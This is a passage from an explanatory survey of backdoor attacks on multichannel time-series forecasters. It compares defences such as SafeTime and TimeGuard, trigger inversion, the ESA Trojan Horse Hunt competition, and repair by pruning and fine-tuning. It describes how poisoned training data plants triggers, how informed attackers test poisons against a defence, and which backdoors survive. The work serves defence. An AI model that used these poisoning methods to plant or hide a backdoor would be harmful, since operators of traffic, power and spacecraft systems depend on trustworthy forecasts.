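The last step before training is to estimate what the flagged channels would have shown without the attack. The defender uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients:

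estimate at time t = b₀ + b₁ × x₁(t) + b₂ × x₂(t) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the readings of the unflagged channels at the same time. The defender fits the coefficients on the rest of the record, leaving out suspicious stretches and readings that fit badly.

In the traffic example, the attacker planted the target pattern at steps 105 to 111. Suppose a clean detector on a nearby road normally counts half as many vehicles, so the regression doubles its readings.

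| Step | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 | 109 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted reading | 66 | 72 | 78 | 84 | 78 | 72 | 66 |
| Nearby clean detector | 31 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| Estimate | 62 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 60 |
| Original reading, unknown to the defender | 62 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 58 | 57 | 59 |

The estimates are off by less than one vehicle on average. The defender uses them only as the futures the model should predict and leaves the histories unchanged. The model therefore trains on examples where ordinary traffic follows the trigger, and learns to ignore the trigger.

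SafeTime replaces all the futures in a flagged channel, including those that look normal, because the search may have missed some events. The model therefore never trains on the channel's real futures. This loss matters little when the other channels are good substitutes. On the traffic datasets and Electricity, they explained 93% to 98% of the variation in a typical channel. On Weather, they explained less than half of the variation in four of the 21 channels.

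After this, the owner can train any type of forecaster in the usual way.

### How well SafeTime works

SafeTime found 99.8% of the channels attacked by BackTime and the same share of those attacked by TDBA. About 95% of the channels it flagged in the BackTime data were poisoned, as were 99% of those it flagged in the TDBA data.

Retraining on the new futures reduced BackTime's average implanted effect from 0.644 to 0.013. If the defender had known exactly which channels and steps the attacker had changed, the effect would have been 0.011, so better detection could hardly improve the result. TDBA's effect fell from 0.185 to 0.030. For DEBA-MTS and IFBA, the remaining effect was at most 0.051 in FEDformer, but IFBA's was up to 0.124 in iTransformer.

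The remaining effect of BackTime's trigger was smaller than the 0.115 measured in models trained on clean data, which had never learned to ignore the trigger.

In the paper's experiments, either the triggers or the planted futures were enough to expose the attack, although its title attributes detection to the futures. SafeTime flagged all 107 attacked channels when the researchers kept the synchronised triggers but restored the natural futures, and again when they kept the planted futures but removed the triggers. The trigger-only poison barely works, so a flag shows that the data contains an unusual repeated movement, which may or may not be able to plant a backdoor.

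SafeTime usually made forecasts more accurate because it removed misleading training data. The forecasting error on clean data fell by an average of 8.0% in the BackTime tests, and by 30% on Electricity, where the poison had done the most damage.

### False flags

SafeTime wrongly flagged 16 channels across the five clean datasets. Eight were among the 21 channels of the Weather dataset, three other datasets had two or three each, and the fifth had none. A few flags in a weather series are therefore poor evidence of an attack.

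The false flags on the clean Weather data raised the forecasting error by 4.4% on average, though Informer's error rose by 37% and TimesNet's fell by 13%. On the other clean datasets, the average error rose by at most 0.22%.

The worst case was the DEBA-MTS attack on the Weather dataset. SafeTime flagged the six attacked channels and nine others, leaving six channels from which to estimate the 15 it had flagged. The backdoor disappeared, but FEDformer's clean error tripled, from 10.1 to 30.3. Clean error also rose by 5% to 32% on four datasets poisoned with IFBA, even though SafeTime wrongly flagged few channels.

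An owner can check before training whether the estimates are good enough to use. They probably aren't if SafeTime flags most of the channels, or if the unflagged channels predict a flagged one badly outside the suspicious stretches.

### The two defences compared

Obioma and colleagues tested TimeGuard and their own defence, SafeTime, on the same poisoned series. The comparison is therefore not independent, but they ran TimeGuard from its official code with its published settings. The table gives BackTime's attack success rates, averaged over six forecasters, and the change in error on clean data relative to the undefended model.

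| Dataset | No defence | No defence, no trigger | SafeTime | TimeGuard | Clean error, SafeTime | Clean error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.787 | 0.182 | 0.162 | 0.201 | −3.6% | +2.2% |
| PEMS04 | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.240 | −1.3% | +3.0% |
| PEMS08 | 0.746 | 0.217 | 0.196 | 0.244 | −0.5% | +4.5% |
| Weather | 0.880 | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.692 | −4.7% | +0.9% |
| Electricity | 0.854 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.178 | −30.2% | +9.2% |

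On traffic data, both defences removed most of the backdoor. SafeTime was slightly better on average, but TimeGuard did better with TimesNet on all three traffic datasets. The two defences differed much more on Weather, where TimeGuard left most of the backdoor in place.

That result is hard to reconcile with TimeGuard's original tests. With TimesNet on Weather, Nguyen and colleagues found that TimeGuard raised BackTime's attack error from 24.4 to 87.0. In the later comparison, it raised the error for the same forecaster and dataset by only 11%. The two groups may have attacked different channels, which matters a great deal in a dataset that mixes air pressure with rainfall. Nguyen and colleagues also tried several settings for the neighbour search. TimeGuard's performance on weather data will remain uncertain until someone repeats both tests with the same poisoned series.

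On Electricity, customers' daily cycles are so regular that ordinary windows also have close neighbours. TimeGuard probably discards a lot of useful data as a result, which would explain its larger clean error there.

TimeGuard did not help against TDBA, whose success rate was 0.540 without a defence and 0.551 with TimeGuard. SafeTime reduced it to 0.320. When BackTime's planted copies contained natural variation, as in the earlier noisy-poison tests, the average success rate was 0.440 with TimeGuard and 0.144 with SafeTime. Such variation is a realistic weakness for TimeGuard because it depends on close matches between individual windows.

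SafeTime also takes less computing time when an owner trains several models on the same series, because it runs only once per series. On a single CPU core, it took between 75 seconds on Weather and 796 seconds on PEMS03. TimeGuard added 301 to 924 seconds of GPU time for every model.

### Attackers who know the defence

Both groups also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked. TimeGuard still helped against such an attacker on PEMS03, raising the attack error from 15.3 to 30.6. The error had reached 39.3 with TimeGuard under the ordinary attack, so knowing the defence helped the attacker somewhat.

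SafeTime found 351 of the 352 attacked channels across the five datasets, even against the well-informed attacker described earlier, who could test poisons on the defence in advance. The implanted effects of the main multichannel attacks ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 without a defence and were at most 0.015 after retraining.

The exception was one customer's channel in Electricity, which SafeTime never flagged. A backdoor confined to that channel kept an effect of about 0.5. SafeTime also missed a single-channel attack on PEMS03, but that attack's effect was only 0.135 to begin with. In a weak multichannel attack on PEMS04, it flagged only 11 of the 31 channels attacked.

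One surviving channel is far less than an attacker who wanted 96 hoped for, but it could be enough for someone who cares about a particular road or substation.

SafeTime catches many single-channel attacks. It flagged the poisoned channel in all 15 tests of BackTime's ordinary attack. But flagging the channel didn't always stop the attack from working. With iTransformer on PEMS03, the attack's success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.54, because this forecaster reacts to BackTime's triggers even when trained on clean data.

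The researchers designed these attacks themselves and tried 70 candidate poisons in the main search. An outside attacker with more time or a different idea might design a more effective attack.

### When the assumptions don't hold

SafeTime assumes that the series has a daily cycle, that the channels are correlated and that the attacker has poisoned only a minority of them. All five test datasets have daily cycles. Daily exchange rates have only one value per day, so there are no times of day to compare, and a short batch of new data for a model update may contain too few days. The method also compares weekdays with weekends, so weekly cycles could cause problems, although the comparison between channels should correct for some of this.

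The estimates depend on other channels that carry similar information. A single-channel series has none, and a seven-channel series such as ETTm1 may have too few. Obioma and colleagues did not test SafeTime on ETTm1.

When BackTime attacked half of the channels, SafeTime usually still found nearly all of them. But in the Electricity series poisoned for PatchTST, SafeTime found only one of the 160 attacked channels and left an implanted effect of 0.949.

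TimeGuard is the more natural choice for data without a daily cycle or a clean majority of channels, because it needs neither. On daily exchange rates, it raised BackTime's attack error from 0.050 to 0.119, but also raised the clean error by 12%. When BackTime poisoned every channel of PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the attack error from 13.0 to 25.3, which weakened the backdoor but probably did not remove it.

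Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that TimeGuard also has trouble with poison that resembles a common movement, such as a steady rise. Excluding all windows with that movement would remove behaviour that the forecaster needs to learn, while keeping them could preserve the backdoor.

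## Checking and repairing a finished model

TimeGuard and SafeTime both need the training series, so neither helps someone who has only a trained model. That person can search the model for a trigger, or try to weaken a possible backdoor without knowing its trigger.

### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the model and works back to the input. The tester adds a small change to the recent readings, measures how far the forecast moves, and adjusts the change so that the forecast moves further. In a simple version, the tester looks for the change δ that maximises

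(average of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over many histories x) − λ × ‖δ‖

where f(x) is the forecast from history x, the double bars measure size, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. Averaging over many histories favours a change that works almost anywhere, as a trigger should.

One way to search a finished forecaster for a trigger is adapted from Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers. In the original method, the tester looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign any picture to one chosen class, then repeats the search for every other class. A forecaster has no classes, so the tester can only look for changes that have a suspiciously large effect on the forecast.

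Suppose a traffic model normally forecasts the average of the last four readings. Its backdoor adds 18 vehicles to the forecast when those readings fluctuate by +3, −3, +4 and −2. The model has also learned from real traffic to forecast a further fall after a sudden drop in the count, because such a drop usually means a crash. On a road with a steady 60 vehicles per step, the tester tries four changes to the readings, all of the same average size.

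| Change to the last four readings | Next forecast | Movement per vehicle of change |
|---|---|---|
| +3, +3, +3, +3 | 63 | 1.0 |
| 0, 0, 0, +12 | 63 | 1.0 |
| +3, −3, +4, −2 | 78.5 | 6.2 |
| 0, 0, −6, −6 | 40 | 6.7 |

The trigger has six times the effect of an ordinary change, but the start of a crash has a slightly larger effect. A search for the strongest response would therefore return the start of the crash, which is a false trigger.

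The search can also return false triggers because clean models react strongly to some unusual inputs, as the tests of BackTime's and TDBA's triggers on clean models showed. Or it may find a variant of the real trigger, such as the same shape a few steps later. If a clean model of the same type is available, the tester can try the candidate trigger on both models. A candidate that changes only the suspect model's forecast is much better evidence of a backdoor, although an expert still has to decide whether the model learned the response from legitimate new data.

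### The Trojan Horse Hunt

The European Space Agency ran a public competition on this problem from May to August 2025. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition and its results. The task imitates a security check on an updated model, in which the auditor has the old, trusted version and the new one but not the data used for the update.

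The organisers took 14 years of telemetry from one space mission, chose three channels with clear cycles, and averaged the readings into ten-minute steps. They used the resulting 736,417 steps to train a clean N-HiTS model, a neural network that forecasts slow and fast movements separately and adds the forecasts together. The agency is considering this type of model for operational use. The model received 400 steps of history, or almost three days, and forecast the next 400.

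The organisers then fine-tuned 45 copies of the clean model. For 44 of them, half of the fine-tuning data contained a trigger that repeated at regular intervals, and each model had a different trigger. The poisoned half covered about 170 days, a thirtieth of the whole record. Each trigger lasted 75 steps, or 12.5 hours, and affected one, two or all three channels. The remaining copy, number 37, was a control fine-tuned on clean data.

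In this attack, the target pattern is a copy of the trigger. The attacker also adds the trigger to the existing readings instead of overwriting them. If T is the trigger, the backdoored model f_p and the clean model f_c satisfy

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

The model learns this because the copies of the trigger are regularly spaced, so when one is in the history, the next is often in the future that the model has to predict.

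Participants received the clean telemetry, the clean model and the 45 suspect models. They knew the length of the trigger and that the forecast would repeat it, but not its shape, the delay before the copy appeared, or how the organisers had planted the trigger. The organisers had also checked that the clean model did not react significantly to any trigger, and had discarded triggers they couldn't plant successfully, so participants had assurances that a real auditor would lack.

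### Scoring a reconstruction

Each reconstruction consisted of 225 values, 75 for each channel. Its score was

average of min(|reconstructed value − true value| / range of the true trigger, 1)

where the range always includes zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. For example, if a trigger swings between −0.05 and +0.05 and every reconstructed value is off by 0.01, the score is 0.10.

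An all-zero submission scored 0.173, largely because most triggers affected only one channel and zero was correct for the other two. A score of 0.15 is therefore only slightly better than submitting all zeros. For the control model, any nonzero value counted as the maximum error.

The organisers used 15 models for a public ranking, which teams could consult while improving their methods, and the other 30 for the final result.

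### What the teams achieved

The competition attracted 217 teams. Half of them did better than a blank answer, and 34% beat the organisers' own baseline method. Many of these had reused a notebook that one participant, MichaelHiggins212, published during the competition. Only 14 teams improved on that notebook.

| Solution | Final score | Error relative to a blank answer | Computing time for all 45 models |
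|---|---|---|---|
| AmbrosM (1st) | 0.044 | 26% | 13 h 7 min |
| ESA Sports (2nd) | 0.051 | 30% | 1 h 2 min |
| Shotte (3rd) | 0.057 | 33% | – |
| Public notebook | 0.098 | 57% | 7 h 9 min |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 87% | 42 min |

The difference between 0.10 and 0.05 is large in practice. The public notebook missed four triggers completely and gave eight others the wrong shape. An expert could recognise the real trigger from most of the winner's reconstructions. The winning method took about 17 minutes per model, which is acceptable for a check before deployment.

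### How the best solutions worked

The organisers based their baseline on Neural Cleanse but reversed its preference for small changes. In this attack the forecast only repeats the trigger, so a small trigger has a small effect, and an empty trigger satisfies the copying rule. The baseline therefore rewards large candidates that change the forecast and reappear in it. Kotowski and colleagues considered it too inflexible for practical use.

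AmbrosM, the winner, ranked candidates by a ratio that is simple apart from a small constant:

(size of the forecast's response) / (difference between the response and the candidate)^1.3

A good candidate produces a strong response that looks like the candidate itself. AmbrosM first tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps, lines and square waves, at each of five positions in the history. AmbrosM then refined the best one with repeated small adjustments, including stretching, shifting and smoothing, and finally with gradient descent, which gradually changes all the values to improve the ratio.

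In the last refinement, AmbrosM used the copying rule directly, repeatedly replacing the candidate with the model's response to it. Suppose the real trigger peaks at 10 and the candidate peaks at 6. If the model's response peaks at 9, that response becomes the next candidate, and the next response may peak even closer to 10. This works only when each response is closer to the real trigger than the candidate that produced it.

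ESA Sports began with 100 random candidates and improved them over 50 rounds by keeping the better ones, combining them and adding small random changes. The team also used gradient descent on the best fifth in each round and smoothed the final shapes.

Both teams tested candidates at several positions in the history, which made the reconstructions much more accurate. They also set a channel to zero when its reconstructed trigger was very weak. All the top teams did something similar, and it helped because most triggers left at least one channel untouched.

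Both teams' ranking formulas used only the suspect model's forecasts, even though the clean model was available, so a clean reference may be unnecessary for this kind of search. The organisers had expected some leading teams to compare the parameters of the clean and poisoned models, but none of the seven documented solutions did. Teams whose solutions were not documented may have tried it and failed.

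### Triggers that stayed hard to recover

An inverted sine wave was among the easiest triggers to find. The organisers had shown participants a sine wave as an example, so many participants probably included something similar in their searches from the start.

The hardest trigger to reconstruct was a tall square wave in two channels, for which the best score was 0.043. ESA Sports found its timing and height but smoothed the corners so much that it resembled a sine wave. Shotte recovered the square shape but made it far too small, apparently because the method limited most triggers to a height of 0.05.

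Smoothing also spoiled ESA Sports' reconstruction of a trigger that was a rapid random oscillation. AmbrosM and Shotte recovered this trigger well, which shows that a search can find a shape nobody would guess. But smoothing can remove noise from one reconstruction and destroy another, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which is happening.

When the trigger was a wave that faded towards both ends, the top teams found its shape but placed it slightly too early or too late, because the poisoned model reacted to shifted versions almost as strongly as to the original. The organisers had left out triggers for which this problem was more extreme. A small shift hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists.

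The results provide little evidence about false alarms, because only one of the 45 models was clean. AmbrosM's method stopped by itself on that model. ESA Sports' search never settled on an answer, so the team set the trigger to zero by hand. Estimating the false alarm rate would require testing many more clean models.

These methods also seem unlikely to find a BackTime trigger. BackTime's target pattern doesn't resemble its trigger, so the tester couldn't use the copying rule that the best solutions relied on. The tester also wouldn't know the trigger's length, and on PEMS03 would have to search 358 channels instead of three. IMS, the borrowed defence that imitates the trigger, probably failed partly because it had to search so many channels. The organisers of the Trojan Horse Hunt recommend using BackTime and BadTime triggers in future competitions.

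### Pruning and fine-tuning

A defender can try to repair a model without finding the trigger. Pruning removes the units that respond least to clean data, on the theory that the backdoor uses units that aren't necessary for forecasting normal data. Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to weaken the link between the trigger and the target pattern. Fine-pruning combines the two methods.

Xiang and colleagues tested all three on TimesNet models with a BadTime backdoor. They pruned the least active 90% of units in the network's last block, fine-tuned for ten epochs, and varied the share of the training data available for the repair. A victim who outsourced the training still has the original clean data, so a repair is worthwhile only if it takes much less work than retraining.

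The table gives removal rates averaged over three runs. A rate of 100% means the triggered forecasts are as far from the target pattern as a clean model's.

| Dataset | Repair | 5% of the data | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Pruning | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| ETTh1 | Fine-tuning | 52% | 65% | 81% | 89% |
| ETTh1 | Fine-pruning | 68% | 75% | 87% | 96% |
| ETTm1 | Pruning | 28% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
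| ETTm1 | Fine-tuning | 18% | 29% | 57% | 86% |
| ETTm1 | Fine-pruning | 54% | 69% | 81% | 98% |
| Weather | Pruning | 13% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Weather | Fine-tuning | 20% | 34% | 66% | 95% |
| Weather | Fine-pruning | 21% | 30% | 48% | 62% |

Pruning alone left most of the backdoor in place. More data didn't help, because the defender uses it only to rank the units, and a small sample gives nearly the same ranking. BadTime's trigger begins as a piece of real data, so it probably activates many of the units the model relies on to process ordinary readings.

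Fine-tuning removed steadily more of the backdoor as the amount of data increased, but with 5% of the Weather data it removed only about 20%. The attack error on Weather was 0.795 for a clean TimesNet and 0.202 for the backdoored one. Closing 20% of that gap would raise the backdoored model's error to about 0.32, and its forecast would still follow the attacker's pattern closely.

Defenders can't rely on a fixed percentage of the training data to decide how much they need for a repair. ETTh1, which has hourly readings, is the smallest of the three datasets, yet fine-tuning with 5% of its data removed more of the backdoor's effect than it did on the other two. Pruning before fine-tuning helped on both ETT datasets but made the repair worse on Weather when the defender had at least 10% of the data. Defenders can't predict from these results whether pruning first will help on a new dataset.

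Clean error doesn't help with this choice. All three repairs kept it within 0.05 standard deviations of a clean model's, whether they removed 12% of the backdoor or 98%. The removal rate is more informative, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate it.

### Repair without trusted data

If the attacker poisoned the series itself, the owner may have no clean data for a repair. Obioma and colleagues tested this case on models poisoned by BackTime and TDBA. They fine-tuned or pruned only the last layer, using either the poisoned series or a clean part of it. The table gives the average attack success rates.

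| Repair | BackTime | TDBA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.540 |
| Fine-tuning on the poisoned series | 0.783 | 0.545 |
| Fine-pruning on the poisoned series | 0.692 | 0.564 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 0.552 | 0.482 |
| Fine-pruning on clean data | 0.354 | 0.534 |

Further training on the poisoned series barely weakened BackTime's backdoor, as expected, because the series still contained the triggers and target patterns. Further training on clean data weakened it more, but the trigger still worked far more often than after retraining on SafeTime's corrected series, which cut its success rate to 0.138. The fine-pruning averages leave out models that lost too much accuracy at every pruning level, so they may overstate how well fine-pruning works.

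TDBA's rate changed little under any of these repairs, since there was less of a backdoor to remove.

These results may be weak partly because only the last layer was adjusted. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, as a defender with clean data probably should. In the tests of thirteen borrowed defences, fine-tuning on clean data also helped only partly.

### When to retrain

An owner with enough trusted data should usually train a new model from scratch, because forecasters like those in these experiments are small. On a single high-end GPU, Xiang and colleagues measured about 6 seconds for one pass through ETTh1 with TimesNet and 139 seconds for Electricity. Nguyen and colleagues needed an average of 36 minutes for a complete training run on PEMS03. Fine-tuning for ten epochs on half the data involves as many training examples as five passes through all of it, and the owner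 still wouldn't know whether the backdoor was gone.

The owner should retrain the model from new random parameters, on a computer that the original supplier doesn't control. Otherwise the attacker in the outsourced-training scenario could plant the backdoor again. Retraining removes what the attacker planted but doesn't make the model immune to manipulated inputs.

If the owner has the training series but doesn't trust it, retraining on the same data would recreate the backdoor. The owner should clean the series first, or use a defence such as TimeGuard during training.

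Repair makes more sense when only a small amount of recent data is trustworthy and the model has to stay in use. The owner can fine-tune the whole network on that data and also try fine-pruning, but should treat either result as temporary. If trigger inversion has produced a suspicious candidate, the owner can measure the model's response to it before and after the repair. If the response hardly changes, the repair has not removed it. Its disappearance is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the candidate may not have been the real trigger.

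An owner with no usable training data has fewer options. If the suspicious model is an update, the owner can go back to the previous version, as long as that version is trustworthy. For a spacecraft, a few weeks of slightly less accurate forecasts would probably be better than repeated false fault warnings. If there is no earlier version, trigger inversion is worth trying, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the model is clean. Until a replacement is ready, a person should review the suspect model's forecasts before anyone acts on them.

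### Pretrained models from third parties

Retraining is much harder for time-series foundation models such as TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. Developers train these large forecasters on data from many fields so that a buyer can apply them to a new series with little or no further training. The buyer rarely sees all the training data and usually couldn't afford to repeat the training.

No published study appears to examine a backdoor planted during the original training of such a model. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* covers six of them, including these three, but its attacks only change the input to a finished model. *Mind the Intention* excludes forecasters built on large language models, partly because it is unclear how practical it would be to plant a controllable backdoor in one.

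Nguyen and colleagues tested their defence, TimeGuard, on a forecaster built on a language model. It raised the attack error at least fivefold and changed the clean error by only 3.8%. This suggests that a buyer can use the defence when adapting a pretrained model to a suspect series. TimeGuard doesn't help with a backdoor already in the model when the buyer received it.

Evidence from classifiers suggests that such a backdoor could survive adaptation. According to Xiang and colleagues, the 2020 attack on pretrained time series classifiers carried over to the new tasks for which users adapted them. In the BadTime repairs, fine-tuning on 5% or 10% of the training data also left a considerable part of the backdoor in place. A buyer who adapts a foundation model to a few months of local data might therefore not remove a backdoor. This evidence is indirect, however, because the local data would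 differ from the original training data and the model would be much larger.

The attacker would also face difficulties, because a trigger in a general forecaster would have to work on series the attacker has never seen, with unknown units, time steps and channels. But one poisoned model could reach many buyers.

A buyer with trusted local data can train a small forecaster on it and run it alongside the foundation model. The small model wouldn't contain the same backdoor, so the two forecasts should differ when a trigger appears. They will also differ without a trigger, especially if the foundation model is more accurate. The buyer would therefore have to learn how much the forecasts usually differ, and check the recent readings for a trigger whenever the gap is much larger.
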